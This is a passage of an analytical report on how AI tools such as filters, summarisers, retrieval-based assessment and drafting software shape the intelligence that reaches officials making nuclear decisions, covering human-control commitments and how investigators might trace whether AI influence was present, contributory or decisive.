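# How AI influences intelligence analysis for nuclear decisions, and how that influence can be traced

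## How intelligence reaches officials who decide on nuclear matters

Governments collect and analyse intelligence to learn what other states are doing with nuclear materials, nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft that could carry those weapons. Presidents, ministers and commanders depend on this work because they can seldom inspect the evidence themselves. Over roughly the past decade, intelligence agencies and armed forces have added machine-learning tools to the work. The tools sort satellite images, translate intercepted speech, summarise reports and, more recently, draft them. AI-enriched intelligence is intelligence produced wholly or partly with such tools. Governments keep nearly everything about nuclear intelligence secret, so most public evidence on AI-enriched intelligence comes from conventional military operations, simulations and non-nuclear research.

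A president may have to decide whether to launch under warning, which means firing missiles when an enemy attack appears to be on its way but has not yet landed. Leaders also raise and lower the alert level of their forces, order strikes on other states' nuclear programmes, usually with conventional weapons, and stop ships that they suspect of carrying nuclear cargo. A mistake in any of these decisions could start a war, though only launch under warning is itself a decision to use nuclear weapons.

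### From a question to a briefing

The American system is the best documented. Suppose a U.S. president's advisers want to know whether a foreign state is building a hidden enrichment plant, which concentrates uranium and can produce material for a bomb. Their staff put the question to the intelligence agencies. Collection managers then turn it into assignments for particular satellites, listening posts and human sources, which intelligence officers call tasking.

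The next step is collection. The National Reconnaissance Office operates the satellites that photograph the site, the National Security Agency intercepts communications, and officers of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) meet people who may know something. Technical specialists look for physical traces such as radioactive particles in the air. Linguists and imagery analysts then put the raw material into a form that others can use. By this stage the agencies hold far more material than anyone could read, so people or software must filter it by selecting which items an analyst will see, and in what order. Keyword searches and priority lists did this filtering for decades, and machine-learning tools now do a growing share of it.

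An imagery analyst can report that trucks are hauling rock from a hillside tunnel, but can't tell from the photograph alone what the tunnel is for. An all-source analyst combines the image with intercepts, human reports, trade records and advice from nuclear weapons laboratories to write an all-source assessment, a judgement that draws on every available kind of intelligence. Supervisors edit the draft, and analysts at other agencies contest or accept its wording. The report becomes finished intelligence once the agency has put it in standard form and released it to its readers. A briefer takes it to the official, often as a short item in the President's Daily Brief, and brings back questions that start the process again.

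Each handover leaves out some material, and the next person usually cannot tell what is missing. In this example, a filter picks a few hundred items from many thousands, the all-source analyst reads those, and the president reads perhaps a page based on the analyst's work.

Analysts write that page in estimative language, a set of standard terms that each stand for a range of probability. Under the US directive on analytic standards, "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent, "very likely" 80 to 95 per cent and "almost certain" 95 to 99 per cent. Analysts separately rate their confidence in a judgement as high, moderate or low, based on how sound the evidence behind it is. An analyst can judge an event very likely and still have low confidence in that judgement, for instance because it rests on one source.

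Such ratings can settle a decision. In 2007 Israel asked the United States to bomb a building in the Syrian desert. The CIA had high confidence that the building housed a nuclear reactor, but only low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because analysts could not find a plant for extracting plutonium from the reactor's fuel. President George W. Bush later recalled that he refused because of the low-confidence rating. Israel destroyed the building itself that September.

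### Minutes, days and months

In the Syrian case, analysts had several months to commission new photographs, compare the building with known reactors and ask colleagues to argue for other explanations. Most decisions to strike a nuclear programme allow time for such checks, although a leader in a hurry can skip them.

Officials deciding whether to stop a ship must do so before its voyage ends, which commonly gives them days or a few weeks. In that time, analysts can trace the owner, check the port records and ask allied services what they know. Boarding the ship then shows whether the intelligence was right, a check that is possible for few other intelligence judgements. In 2003 Western governments had the freighter *BBC China* diverted to an Italian port, where inspectors found centrifuge parts on their way to Libya. If the intelligence had been wrong, the inspectors would have found that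 out too, but the diversion would have caused a diplomatic quarrel.

Changes in alert level take hours or days. Analysts watch for what they call indications and warning, such as mobile launchers leaving their garrisons, warheads coming out of storage, or leaders moving to shelters. There may be time to send a satellite over a base again, but there may also be very little. In October 1973, a small group of American officials raised the alert level of American forces worldwide during a single late-night meeting.

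A president considering a launch under warning, before the incoming missiles land, has only minutes to decide. A missile from a Russian silo needs about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a submarine close to the coast may need less than fifteen minutes. Much of that time is spent detecting the missile, assessing the warning and reaching the president. The warning travels through nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of attack and carry orders to nuclear forces. Infrared satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and ground radars pick up the missiles some minutes later. Crews at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian headquarters, judge whether the signals are real. They can compare the satellite data with the radar data and look for faulty sensors, but they have no time to recruit a source or wait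 for an assessment that draws on every kind of intelligence. *States increasingly rely on nuclear weapons as instruments of national power* (Brussels Signal, 2026) reports an estimate by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) that between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

Earlier intelligence assessments still matter when a president has only minutes to respond to a possible attack. A president who has read for months that the other side is preparing to strike first will probably take an ambiguous radar signal more seriously than one who has read that it is holding an exercise. An AI tool used only to prepare monthly assessments could therefore influence the president's response.

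### Where AI is in use

In this field, "AI" covers very different kinds of software. In a rule-based system, programmers write out the conditions, and the same input always gives the same output. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, explain that nuclear planners have historically preferred software whose reasoning they can follow and verify. Machine-learning software finds patterns in data without explicit instructions. Deep learning, the dominant form today, passes data through many layers of artificial neurons, and even its developers struggle to say why a given input led to a given output. A large language model is a deep-learning system, trained on text, that answers questions, summarises and drafts. It works by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command,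 control and communications*, warned that such models can produce confident-sounding statements with no support in their training data.

Rule-based software has been used in nuclear systems the longest. Mishra and Reiner describe how it identifies missile launches and trajectories from sensor data and passes the result to human operators for validation. They also cite NORAD's account of Pathfinder, a newer tool that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors, previously held in separate systems, into one picture. Machine learning is being adopted more slowly. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, reports that in 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force to filter out false missile tracks by speed, shape and altitude. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology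 that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. Both are development projects, so they are weaker evidence than a system in service would be.

There is less evidence about language models inside NC3. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a February 2025 meeting in Washington of thirty specialists from government, universities and think tanks. It says it was unclear whether the United States was considering generative AI for NC3 at all. Participants pointed out that much of the NC3 network is too old to run modern AI, but thought that related work, including war games and some intelligence functions, might be ready for it.

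The Pentagon's AI priorities since then fit that guess. In June 2026, the analysts Scharre and Depp revisited their article on AI and nuclear stability from two years earlier. They report that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" while the department concentrates on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. It used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in the 2026 war against Iran, a conventional campaign, and Agahi adds that the tools helped to identify targets and greatly shortened targeting time. According to Lawfare, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has promised leading AI models "very soon" on every classified and unclassified network of the department. Salem reports in *STRATCOM* that Admiral Richard Correll, the commander of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces, lists integrating AI among the tasks under way, alongside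 modernising NC3.

The use of AI in American military intelligence is documented, as is the use of older, rule-based AI in missile warning. We can only infer that AI-enriched intelligence already reaches officials when they decide on nuclear matters. The inference is reasonable because the satellites that watch an adversary's conventional forces also watch its missile bases, and a president gets one daily brief, whatever the subject. In September 2026, Isabelle Williams went further in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, writing that AI already supports intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support across the nuclear enterprise. Her evidence for use in practice comes largely from the conventional wars in Ukraine and Iran.

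Other nuclear-armed states disclose even less. Saltini brought together experts from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and found that all five states see value in AI for situational awareness, early detection of threats and decision support, but that there were few official details of their plans. China's armed forces write of "intelligentised" warfare, with AI at every level, but that is a doctrine for war in general. Israel has used a system called Gospel to process battlefield data in conventional fighting. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) notes that there is little clarity on national positions. The institute's 2026 yearbook, as summarised in The News' *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse*, reports that AI use in nuclear command is believed to be at the level of support functions such as maintenance and monitoring.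 Public sources contain almost nothing on Indian, Pakistani or North Korean practice.

### Commitments to human control

Governments have responded to these developments mainly by promising that people will stay in charge. Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, two former officials who worked on the American promise, recount its origin in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. A commission on AI had recommended limits on the technology in decisions to use nuclear weapons, and McGuire suggested at the White House in 2021 that the government adopt the idea. Defence officials found the idea odd because nobody was proposing otherwise. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States then promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar pledge that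 year, in a working paper for the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the two leaders affirmed on 16 November 2024 the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This wording, shared with China, is shorter than the previous version and omits the word "informing". Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary made the same point. Vaddi would not call the text an agreement, only the same sentence in two governments' accounts of one meeting.

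A month later, the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 became law. U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* made it national policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". That principle applies after the president has decided. The section also covers the functioning of the weapons and the validation of messages from command authorities, but not the reports that the president reads before deciding.

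On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The resolution demands human control and oversight over NC3 systems, including those that contain AI. Its preamble comes closer to intelligence than the other texts do, expressing concern about hallucinations, misleading outputs and "induced distortions in decision-making environments". Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, and every nuclear-weapon state opposed the text or abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026). The United States, which voted against it, had objected to a companion resolution on military AI as a step towards centralised global control of the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on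 Military Use of AI*. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for human control and listed early-warning systems among their concerns. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended the conference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure human control* (2026).

Congress may write the American promise into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft act that would bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee left out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The provision was still only committee text in mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate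 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House and Senate versions of the act.

A state could keep all of these promises and still launch because of a machine's error. For example, a language model might summarise a week of reporting on an adversary's missile force and omit the one intercept that mentions a scheduled exercise. The analyst then writes that preparations for an attack are "likely", the briefer repeats it, and the president puts the forces on higher alert or even orders a launch. The president would still have full authority, and a human would have been involved at every step. Williams argues more generally that it is unclear what meaningful human control amounts to if decision-makers rely on AI-generated assessments, or have too little time to do anything else. *Left of Launch*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS),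 a Washington think tank, lists intelligence and indications and warning among the uses of AI that come well before any launch decision and that senior officials may not even recognise.

The 2022 wording includes "informing", so it covers some of the intelligence chain, but how much is unclear. The specialists who met in Washington found no agreement on what human control means in practice, and an analyst who skims a machine-generated summary before forwarding it is arguably "in the loop". Promises about nuclear use also do not apply to a conventional air strike on an enrichment plant or the boarding of a freighter, because neither uses a nuclear weapon.

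The commitments still have value, and their defenders do not claim that they cover everything. McGuire calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" a profound misreading, because he expects AI to improve early warning and wants only the decision to use nuclear weapons reserved for the president. On that view, the pledges are deliberately narrow, ruling out the most dangerous arrangement, a machine that can start a nuclear war by itself, while still allowing useful tools. Scharre and Depp call the US-China statement "a valuable first step", and McGuire notes that China rarely says anything about nuclear policy. The UN resolution put the subject on the agenda of the General Assembly's next session. Vaddi thinks the hard part is putting the shared statements into practice, which would require each side to learn how the other is building AI into its forces, information that both guard closely.

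## How AI tools change what an official reads

An agency can give AI four jobs before a report reaches the president: filtering what collectors bring in, summarising it, assessing what it means and drafting the report. A program that does one of these well may do another badly. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) surveys military systems and argues that a criticism of one type often doesn't apply to another, and that people should name the system they mean. Doing so also helps anyone investigating a bad report, because a filter that drops a genuine intercept and a chatbot that invents one both misinform the president but leave different evidence.

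### Filtering

Suppose that in one week collectors gather 10,000 items on the suspected enrichment plant, including satellite images, intercepted messages, shipping records and news reports. Twenty are relevant to the question. Developers have trained the filter on older items that analysts marked as useful or useless, and it scores each new item by how closely it resembles the useful ones. The analyst sees the items that score above a set threshold, highest first. If the filter keeps 95 per cent of the relevant items and passes 2 per cent of the rest, the analyst receives 19 relevant items and about 200 irrelevant ones.

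Without a filter, an analyst who read 219 of the 10,000 items at random would do far worse, finding on average fewer than one of the twenty. A keyword search would do better than chance, but it would miss any message that used a code word or spelling nobody had thought to search for.

An AI filter may pass an analyst nineteen of a week's twenty relevant items and miss the other. Unaware of the missing item, the analyst writes a report from the nineteen and cites each of them correctly. A reviewer who checks every citation will find nothing wrong. If the filter has a 5 per cent chance of missing each relevant item, independently of the others, it will miss at least one in about 64 per cent of weeks with twenty relevant items. Often this does no harm, because several items make the same point. But the missing item may be the only intercept in which an engineer describes a suspected nuclear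 site as a pumping station.

A filter that learned from past choices gives low scores to anything unfamiliar, so the items it misses are not random. If a state hid its last plant in a hillside and puts the next one in a warehouse, the filter will tend to drop evidence of the warehouse. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, compare this to searching one haystack repeatedly while the rest of the field goes unexamined. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes assessments for ministers, commissioned the study from CETaS, the security centre of Britain's Alan Turing Institute. The study also describes a feedback loop in which a biased model influences what an agency collects next, then becomes more confident from the skewed material that comes back. In the example, collection managers would keep pointing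 satellites at hillsides because the filter keeps turning up hillsides.

An agency can loosen the filter, but its analysts will then have more to read. If the filter passed 10 per cent of the irrelevant items instead of 2 per cent, the analyst would face about 1,000 of them. That may be manageable in a study that takes months but not in a crisis that takes hours.

Some tools send officials alerts instead of lists of things to read. Wood and colleagues describe Palantir's MetaConstellation, a commercial platform that draws on satellites, radars, ship-tracking signals and social media. Palantir says the platform automatically notifies users when the data meet rules those users have set. If something happens that no rule covers, an official will receive no alert and may conclude that nothing has happened.

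To trace a filtering error, an investigator needs records that are not in the report: the scores, the threshold in use at the time, the model version and the rejected items. If the agency has kept them all, the investigator can search the rejected items and find the one that was wrongly excluded. The error may be impossible to trace if the agency deleted the rejected items to save space.

### Summarising

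A language model summarises by writing new text rather than extracting the best sentences, and the length limit forces it to leave something out. The words most easily lost are those that add no new fact, such as "possibly" or "according to one untested source", even though they are often the most important words in intelligence.

An entry in the week's reporting might read, "A new source with second-hand access says the tunnel may house centrifuges. Analysts at one agency think it is a water project." A model might summarize this as "Reporting indicates that the tunnel houses centrifuges." This summary omits the word "may", the weakness of the source and the agency's dissent. It could well pass a check for fabricated facts, because the model has not invented any object, place or event.

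The most direct evidence that AI tools change how certain a finding sounds comes from medicine. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, marked how certain each finding was in 1,200 clinical documents, then had three language models summarise the documents for other clinicians or rewrite them for patients. Without special instructions, the models kept the original level of certainty less than half the time, even when they kept the finding. Most of the errors made findings sound more certain, as when "possible pneumonia" became "pneumonia". Telling the models to preserve uncertainty only partly helped.

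The researchers also asked one of the models how certain a phrase was, and it usually answered correctly. They infer that models have less trouble recognising a caveat than keeping it when the task rewards short, fluent text. The study tested general-purpose models from 2025 on hospital notes, not intercepts, so its rates are weak evidence of how a current classified system would perform. But the pressure to shorten text is the same in hospitals and intelligence agencies.

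Losses also build up when one summary feeds another, as happens on the way to a president. If each summary keeps a given caveat nine times in ten, the caveat will survive four summaries in a row only about two times in three, because a later summary cannot restore what an earlier one left out. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* reports a similar effect in a small experiment with academic papers. The one model tested, in 2026, usually rated a paper's main result as stronger when it had only the abstract, a summary in which the researchers had already trimmed their doubts, than when it had the discussion section.

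A summary can also replace what someone saw with an interpretation of it. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) gives an invented example from counter-espionage. A surveillance team notes that a suspect drove through stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and pulled over. The AI tool summarises this as driving "evasively". The summary omits the details that might make a reader wonder whether the man was lost or drunk. McMahon, a senior US intelligence analyst, points out that American standards require reports to separate information from judgements, and he wants AI tools to quote and cite the original text for the same reason.

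Summaries are still among the most useful things AI gives an analyst. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a research question posed by a US Air Force intelligence unit, calls language models "exceptionally good" at quick overviews of long documents, but raises the question of how anyone could verify that the results meet those standards. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) cites studies in which people tended to prefer machine summaries to human ones and the machine summaries contained fewer fabrications. The preference is weak evidence that the summaries meet those standards, because a summary reads better without caveats.

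Summarizing is the easiest of the four jobs to check afterwards, because an auditor can compare the summary with its source and mark each qualification that was lost. But the auditor needs a saved copy of the summary, and there may not be one if the analyst read it on a screen and closed the window.

### Assessing

An analyst may also ask a chatbot whether the tunnel is an enrichment plant. In a common design called retrieval-augmented generation, software searches the agency's files for passages close in meaning to the question and gives them to a language model along with the question. The model writes one continuous answer based on this text and on patterns it learned in training.

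When an AI model writes a summary from search results, it can mix sources of very different quality. A single sentence may draw on an intercepted call between two officials, a ten-year-old assessment and an anonymous blog post. Unless the developers attach a reliability grade to each passage and the model weighs those grades properly, it may give the intercept no more weight than the blog post. Repetition can also be mistaken for confirmation, because the search may return twenty matching passages from websites that all copied the same rumour.

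Hughes and colleagues add that one model's output often becomes another's input. Suppose an image-recognition model labels some objects beside the tunnel as industrial cooling units, with a score of 70 per cent. If the next program in the chain receives the label without the score, the language model at the end will describe the objects as cooling units without mentioning any uncertainty.

The wording of a question can bias the answer. A search for evidence that the site is an enrichment plant returns passages about enrichment and few about water projects. Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, warns that leaders may in this way get back their own assumptions, presented with the authority of objective analysis. Some evidence suggests that models lean towards "yes" even when the question is neutral. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 forecasting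 questions with known outcomes to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three overestimated on average how often the event would happen. Those models were of the 2024 generation and the questions were general, so the result is only a reason to test current systems for the same lean.

Merging also hides disagreement among people. Yarhi-Milo recalls that in 2011 President Barack Obama's advisers studied much the same data on a compound in Pakistan and disagreed about how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was inside. She imagines an AI system that combines their views into a single probability of 63.7 per cent. The figure looks more exact than any adviser's estimate, but an official reading it can't tell which clues each adviser believed and which they dismissed.

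Hughes and colleagues, on the other hand, recommend that analysts reduce a tool's technical measurements to two, accuracy and past consistency, and then to one rating of "statistical confidence" that helps determine the report's wording. Senior readers have little time, and one official told the researchers that a report which needs skill to interpret "has gone wrong". The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a single rating of a tool's reliability can be useful to a minister, whereas a single number for what several experts think hides differences between them that the minister might want to ask about. CETaS would also keep the technical detail available on request.

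A model's assessment is harder to reconstruct than its summary. An agency can save the question, the retrieved passages, the model version and the answer, but these records don't show how much weight the model gave to a particular source, such as a blog post. If an investigator asks the model to explain its answer, it will generate new text, which may be plausible without accurately describing how it produced the first answer. A better approach is to remove the blog post, rerun the question several times and see whether the answer changes.

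### Drafting

Finished intelligence follows a standard format, with the main judgement at the top, a standard term for likelihood, a confidence rating and a note on sources. Officials have learned to trust this format because analysis, editing and challenge from other agencies normally lie behind it. A language model can produce the same format in seconds, whether or not anyone has done that work. For example, a false report about a Chinese ship reached its readers in this format in 2026, after an analyst had used AI first to reach the conclusion and then to format the report.

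AI-written text does the most harm where it expresses probability. When a trained analyst writes that a state is "likely" to be enriching uranium, the word should reflect someone's estimate of the probability. A model can write "likely" without any such estimate, because the word often appears at that point in similar reports. An official cannot tell from the word alone whether anyone made an estimate.

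Research outside intelligence suggests that models tend to sound sure. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews studies in which models used few hedging words and stated near-maximum confidence regardless of how good their explanations were. In one study, models were less likely to explain a probability when the scenario was more severe. If this also held for intelligence reports, officials making nuclear decisions would be less likely to get explanations in the severe scenarios where they need them.

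*SciZoom* (2026) found that the use of words such as "may" and "suggest" in abstracts of machine-learning papers fell by 22.8 per cent after language models came into wide use. The timing is consistent with the models causing the drop, but fashions in academic writing also change for other reasons.

In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, Pfaff (2026) argues that drafting cannot be separated from thinking. Pfaff teaches at the US National Intelligence University and published the research note in *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's professional journal. It describes generative AI as a "co-author" that frames the problem and supplies explanations before the analyst has formed any. Under time pressure, the analyst ends up judging the AI's proposals. Pfaff expects the drafts to lead analysts towards the most common reading of events, even though analytic standards value dissent. The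 note includes no experiment measuring the strength of this effect, but the mechanism is plausible because models learn from large bodies of text in which common readings appear most often.

Drafting tools could make reports better if used with care. Software can flag a judgement that lacks a confidence rating, or a "likely" in one paragraph that has become "will" in the next. It also saves time that analysts could spend on the evidence.

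An investigator cannot tell from style alone whether AI wrote a particular report. The drop in hedging words appears across thousands of abstracts, but a confident person could also have written a single report with few of them. The useful traces are the saved drafts, the prompts and the time each version appeared. If a complete report appeared four minutes after the first query, that would be strong evidence that nobody had checked it.

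### When agencies share a model

Officials are often reassured when several agencies agree. Agreement should reassure them more when the agencies reached their conclusions separately, and simple arithmetic shows how large the difference can be.

Suppose the president's advisers initially put the probability that the tunnel is an enrichment plant at 5 per cent. Three agencies then report that it is one. Each agency reports a plant in 80 per cent of the cases where there is one, and in 20 per cent of the cases where there is none. A report is therefore four times as likely if the plant exists. One report multiplies the odds of a plant by 4 under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

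A probability of 5 per cent is the same as odds of 1 to 19. If the three reports are independent, each multiplies the odds by 4, which raises them to 64 to 19, a probability of about 77 per cent. But if all three agencies put the same image through the same model and passed on its reading, the second and third reports add no evidence, because they were bound to match the first. The odds then rise only to 4 to 19, or about 17 per cent. In the standard terms of US intelligence, 77 per cent is "likely" and 17 per cent is "very unlikely". An official who wrongly treated the reports as independent could order an air strike on a water project.

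Most real cases would fall between the two figures, because each agency usually has some evidence of its own. But separate evidence does not remove the problem entirely. If the agencies hold different images and the model tends to mistake pumping machinery for cooling units, it can make that mistake on all three agencies' images.

Yarhi-Milo calls the result "synthetic consensus" and expects the CIA, the State Department and the military services to rely on the same underlying models. Public reporting gives this some support. A former senior US official told CNN that the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal, intended for more than 3 million staff, offers versions of Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT, according to Savage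 Minds' *Perilous Surrender*, an opinion piece hostile to the programme. Neither source shows which models produced any particular assessment.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports simulated betting markets in which ten copies of the same model together did no better than one copy working alone. The copies' errors had an average correlation of about 0.68. When n forecasters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their combined forecast is as accurate as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasters, so the ten copies were equivalent to roughly 1.4 independent forecasters.

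Buying models from different companies gives only limited protection against shared errors. In Spiro's experiment, the errors of three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the same formula, the three models together were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people would be equivalent to about 1.9 to 2.5. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even across companies, so better models may not solve the problem.

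The experiments used forecasting and multiple-choice questions, and none involved classified systems. Their results are still relevant to Pfaff's advice to use several models together with human judgement. The advice is sound, but an agency that treats three models as independent sources will overrate their agreement. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that the number of suppliers is a poor guide to independence, and that auditors should measure how the models behave.

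Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"?*, worry about the opposite of false agreement. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, many of them rivals, and each may build its own AI systems. A president in a nuclear crisis could then face several contradictory machine-generated assessments, with no way to judge between them. That would be confusing, but the president would at least know that the assessments disagreed. False agreement can be detected only if someone traces each report back to the evidence and the model behind it.

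### Does AI make analysis worse?

Erskine and Miller think it inevitable that AI will contribute more directly to decisions on war, though they concede that this forecast is speculative. Governments already rely on AI in courts, medicine and aviation, it already shapes decisions on war indirectly through intelligence, and states fear falling behind their rivals. Technology companies have also dropped or worked around their own limits on military use and now promote models for strategic planning.

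One concern is that leaders will defer to AI tools. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it, may grow stronger when the output reads as though the system had deliberated. The human control that governments have promised could then amount to little more than approving an output that nobody present can explain.

Others doubt that AI tools suit nuclear intelligence. Logan (2024), in *Tell Me What You Don’t Know*, argues that intelligence analysis is inherently short of information and knowledge, and that language models would worsen both shortages. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* gives the example of North Korea, where collection is so difficult that an AI system may have plenty of data but little that is relevant. Deliberate falsehoods are a further hazard, and AI makes them easier to produce. A model can also write a full, fluent page about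 a missile base when the agency has almost no information about it.

One reply to these concerns is that analysts already overlook items, lose caveats and count a favourite source twice without AI. An article in War on the Rocks describes human analysis as plagued by cognitive bias and by data that are too plentiful or too poor. Hughes and colleagues cite the 2004 Butler Review, which found that British assessments of Iraq's weapons had failed to reflect the limits of the underlying intelligence. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* adds that an analyst's judgement used to exist only in the analyst's head between reports, whereas software can keep an estimate up to date as evidence arrives.

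British standards require an assessment to be comprehensive. In the CETaS study, Hughes and colleagues warn that an agency that refuses AI may fail to meet that standard if the tools can find what other methods cannot. The filtering example supports their warning, since the analyst with the filter missed one of the twenty relevant items, while an analyst reading at random would have missed nearly all of them. The study also cites decades of research in other fields in which statistical aids improved human decisions, though most of those aids were much simpler than a language model.

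Fortune (2024) reports that the contractor Rhombus Power used generative AI to predict Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine four months ahead, with 80 per cent certainty. One correct forecast shows very little about the company's skill without a list of its other forecasts, including the failures.

The reply is right that critics should compare an AI-assisted analyst with a tired colleague who has 10,000 unread items, rather than with a perfect analyst, who does not exist. But one analyst's bad habit affects that analyst's reports, while a fault in a widely used model can affect every agency in the same week. Reviewers may also miss a fault that they share. Spiro found that the models' errors across five subject areas resembled the errors human forecasters made before ChatGPT existed, and suggests that the models inherited human biases from their training data, but five subject areas are too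 few to be conclusive.

AI models are easier to investigate than analysts in one respect, because an investigator can give a stored model the same material again with one item removed, and repeat this a hundred times. An investigator can't retest an analyst this way, because the analyst will remember the case and know how it turned out.

How an agency sets up the tool may matter as much as whether it uses one. Yarhi-Milo wants AI that challenges decision-makers, generates the best competing explanation and leaves uncertainty visible. An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) proposes a "Chief Skeptic" to counter the groupthink that preceded failures such as the Bay of Pigs invasion. Officials in the CETaS study also suggested using AI to find weaknesses in draft assessments. These uses seem promising because a model can produce arguments against a superior's view that an analyst might withhold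 for fear of harming their career. However, a sceptic built on the same model used to write the draft would miss many of the same errors, so the agency would need to give that role to a person or to a model it had shown to make different errors.

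## Deciding what counts as influence

On the first day of the 2026 war against Iran, an American missile hit a primary school in the town of Minab. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether its staff had used AI to identify the school as a target (Military Times, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, 2026). Sources quoted in Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) blamed people. Officials called the strike "human error" regardless of how the target had been selected, according to New York Times reporting cited in Futurism's *US Military Investigating Whether AI Was Involved in Bombing Elementary School*. Investigators listed overreliance on AI among several contributing factors, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123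 Children* (2026). In late October the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026).

These statements could all be true, even though they seem to conflict. Staff can use a tool, its output can contribute to a mistake, and people can still be to blame for trusting it. An argument about AI's role in a nuclear crisis would be confused in the same way unless investigators first decided what they meant by influence.

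### Present, contributory and decisive

AI is present in a decision if anyone used it in the work behind that decision. It is contributory if its output helped produce the judgement the official acted on, and decisive if the official would have decided differently without it.

An investigator can show that AI was present with just a record of its use, such as a saved prompt or a log entry naming the model. This finding means little by itself, because AI will be present in most decisions, including good ones, if agencies use machine learning to filter most of what they collect.

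To find that AI contributed to a judgement, an investigator has to trace a path from the AI's output to that judgement. Suppose a language model summarised a week of reporting on the hillside tunnel that may hide an enrichment plant. The investigator has to show that the analyst opened the summary before writing, that something in the analyst's report came from it, and that the report reached the president before the decision. If the report arrived after the decision, AI did not contribute to the decision, even if the analyst used the summary.

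To find that AI's influence was decisive, an investigator has to work out what the president would have done without it. That requires evidence of what the president believed before reading the report, how sure the president had to be before acting, and what other information was on its way.

Filters are hard to grade because they produce no text or assessment of their own. The EU's AI Act addresses a similar problem in civilian software. Under the act, a tool for sensitive uses such as visa decisions can be exempt from the strictest rules if it does not materially influence the outcome. In the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a program that sorts visa documents into fixed folders can qualify for this exemption, but one that ranks documents by merit, hides them or labels them "useful" generally cannot. Adding a human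 reviewer does not by itself change that. This is only an analogy, because the act exempts military and national-security systems and the Commission classifies a tool by its intended purpose, before anyone has used it. But the same reasoning applies to a filter in intelligence analysis, which affects the substance of an analyst's judgement just as a person would by choosing what the analyst reads.

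### The but-for test

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, courts in the English-speaking world test for causation mainly by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. The equivalent question for intelligence is whether the president would have made the same decision without the AI-enriched report.

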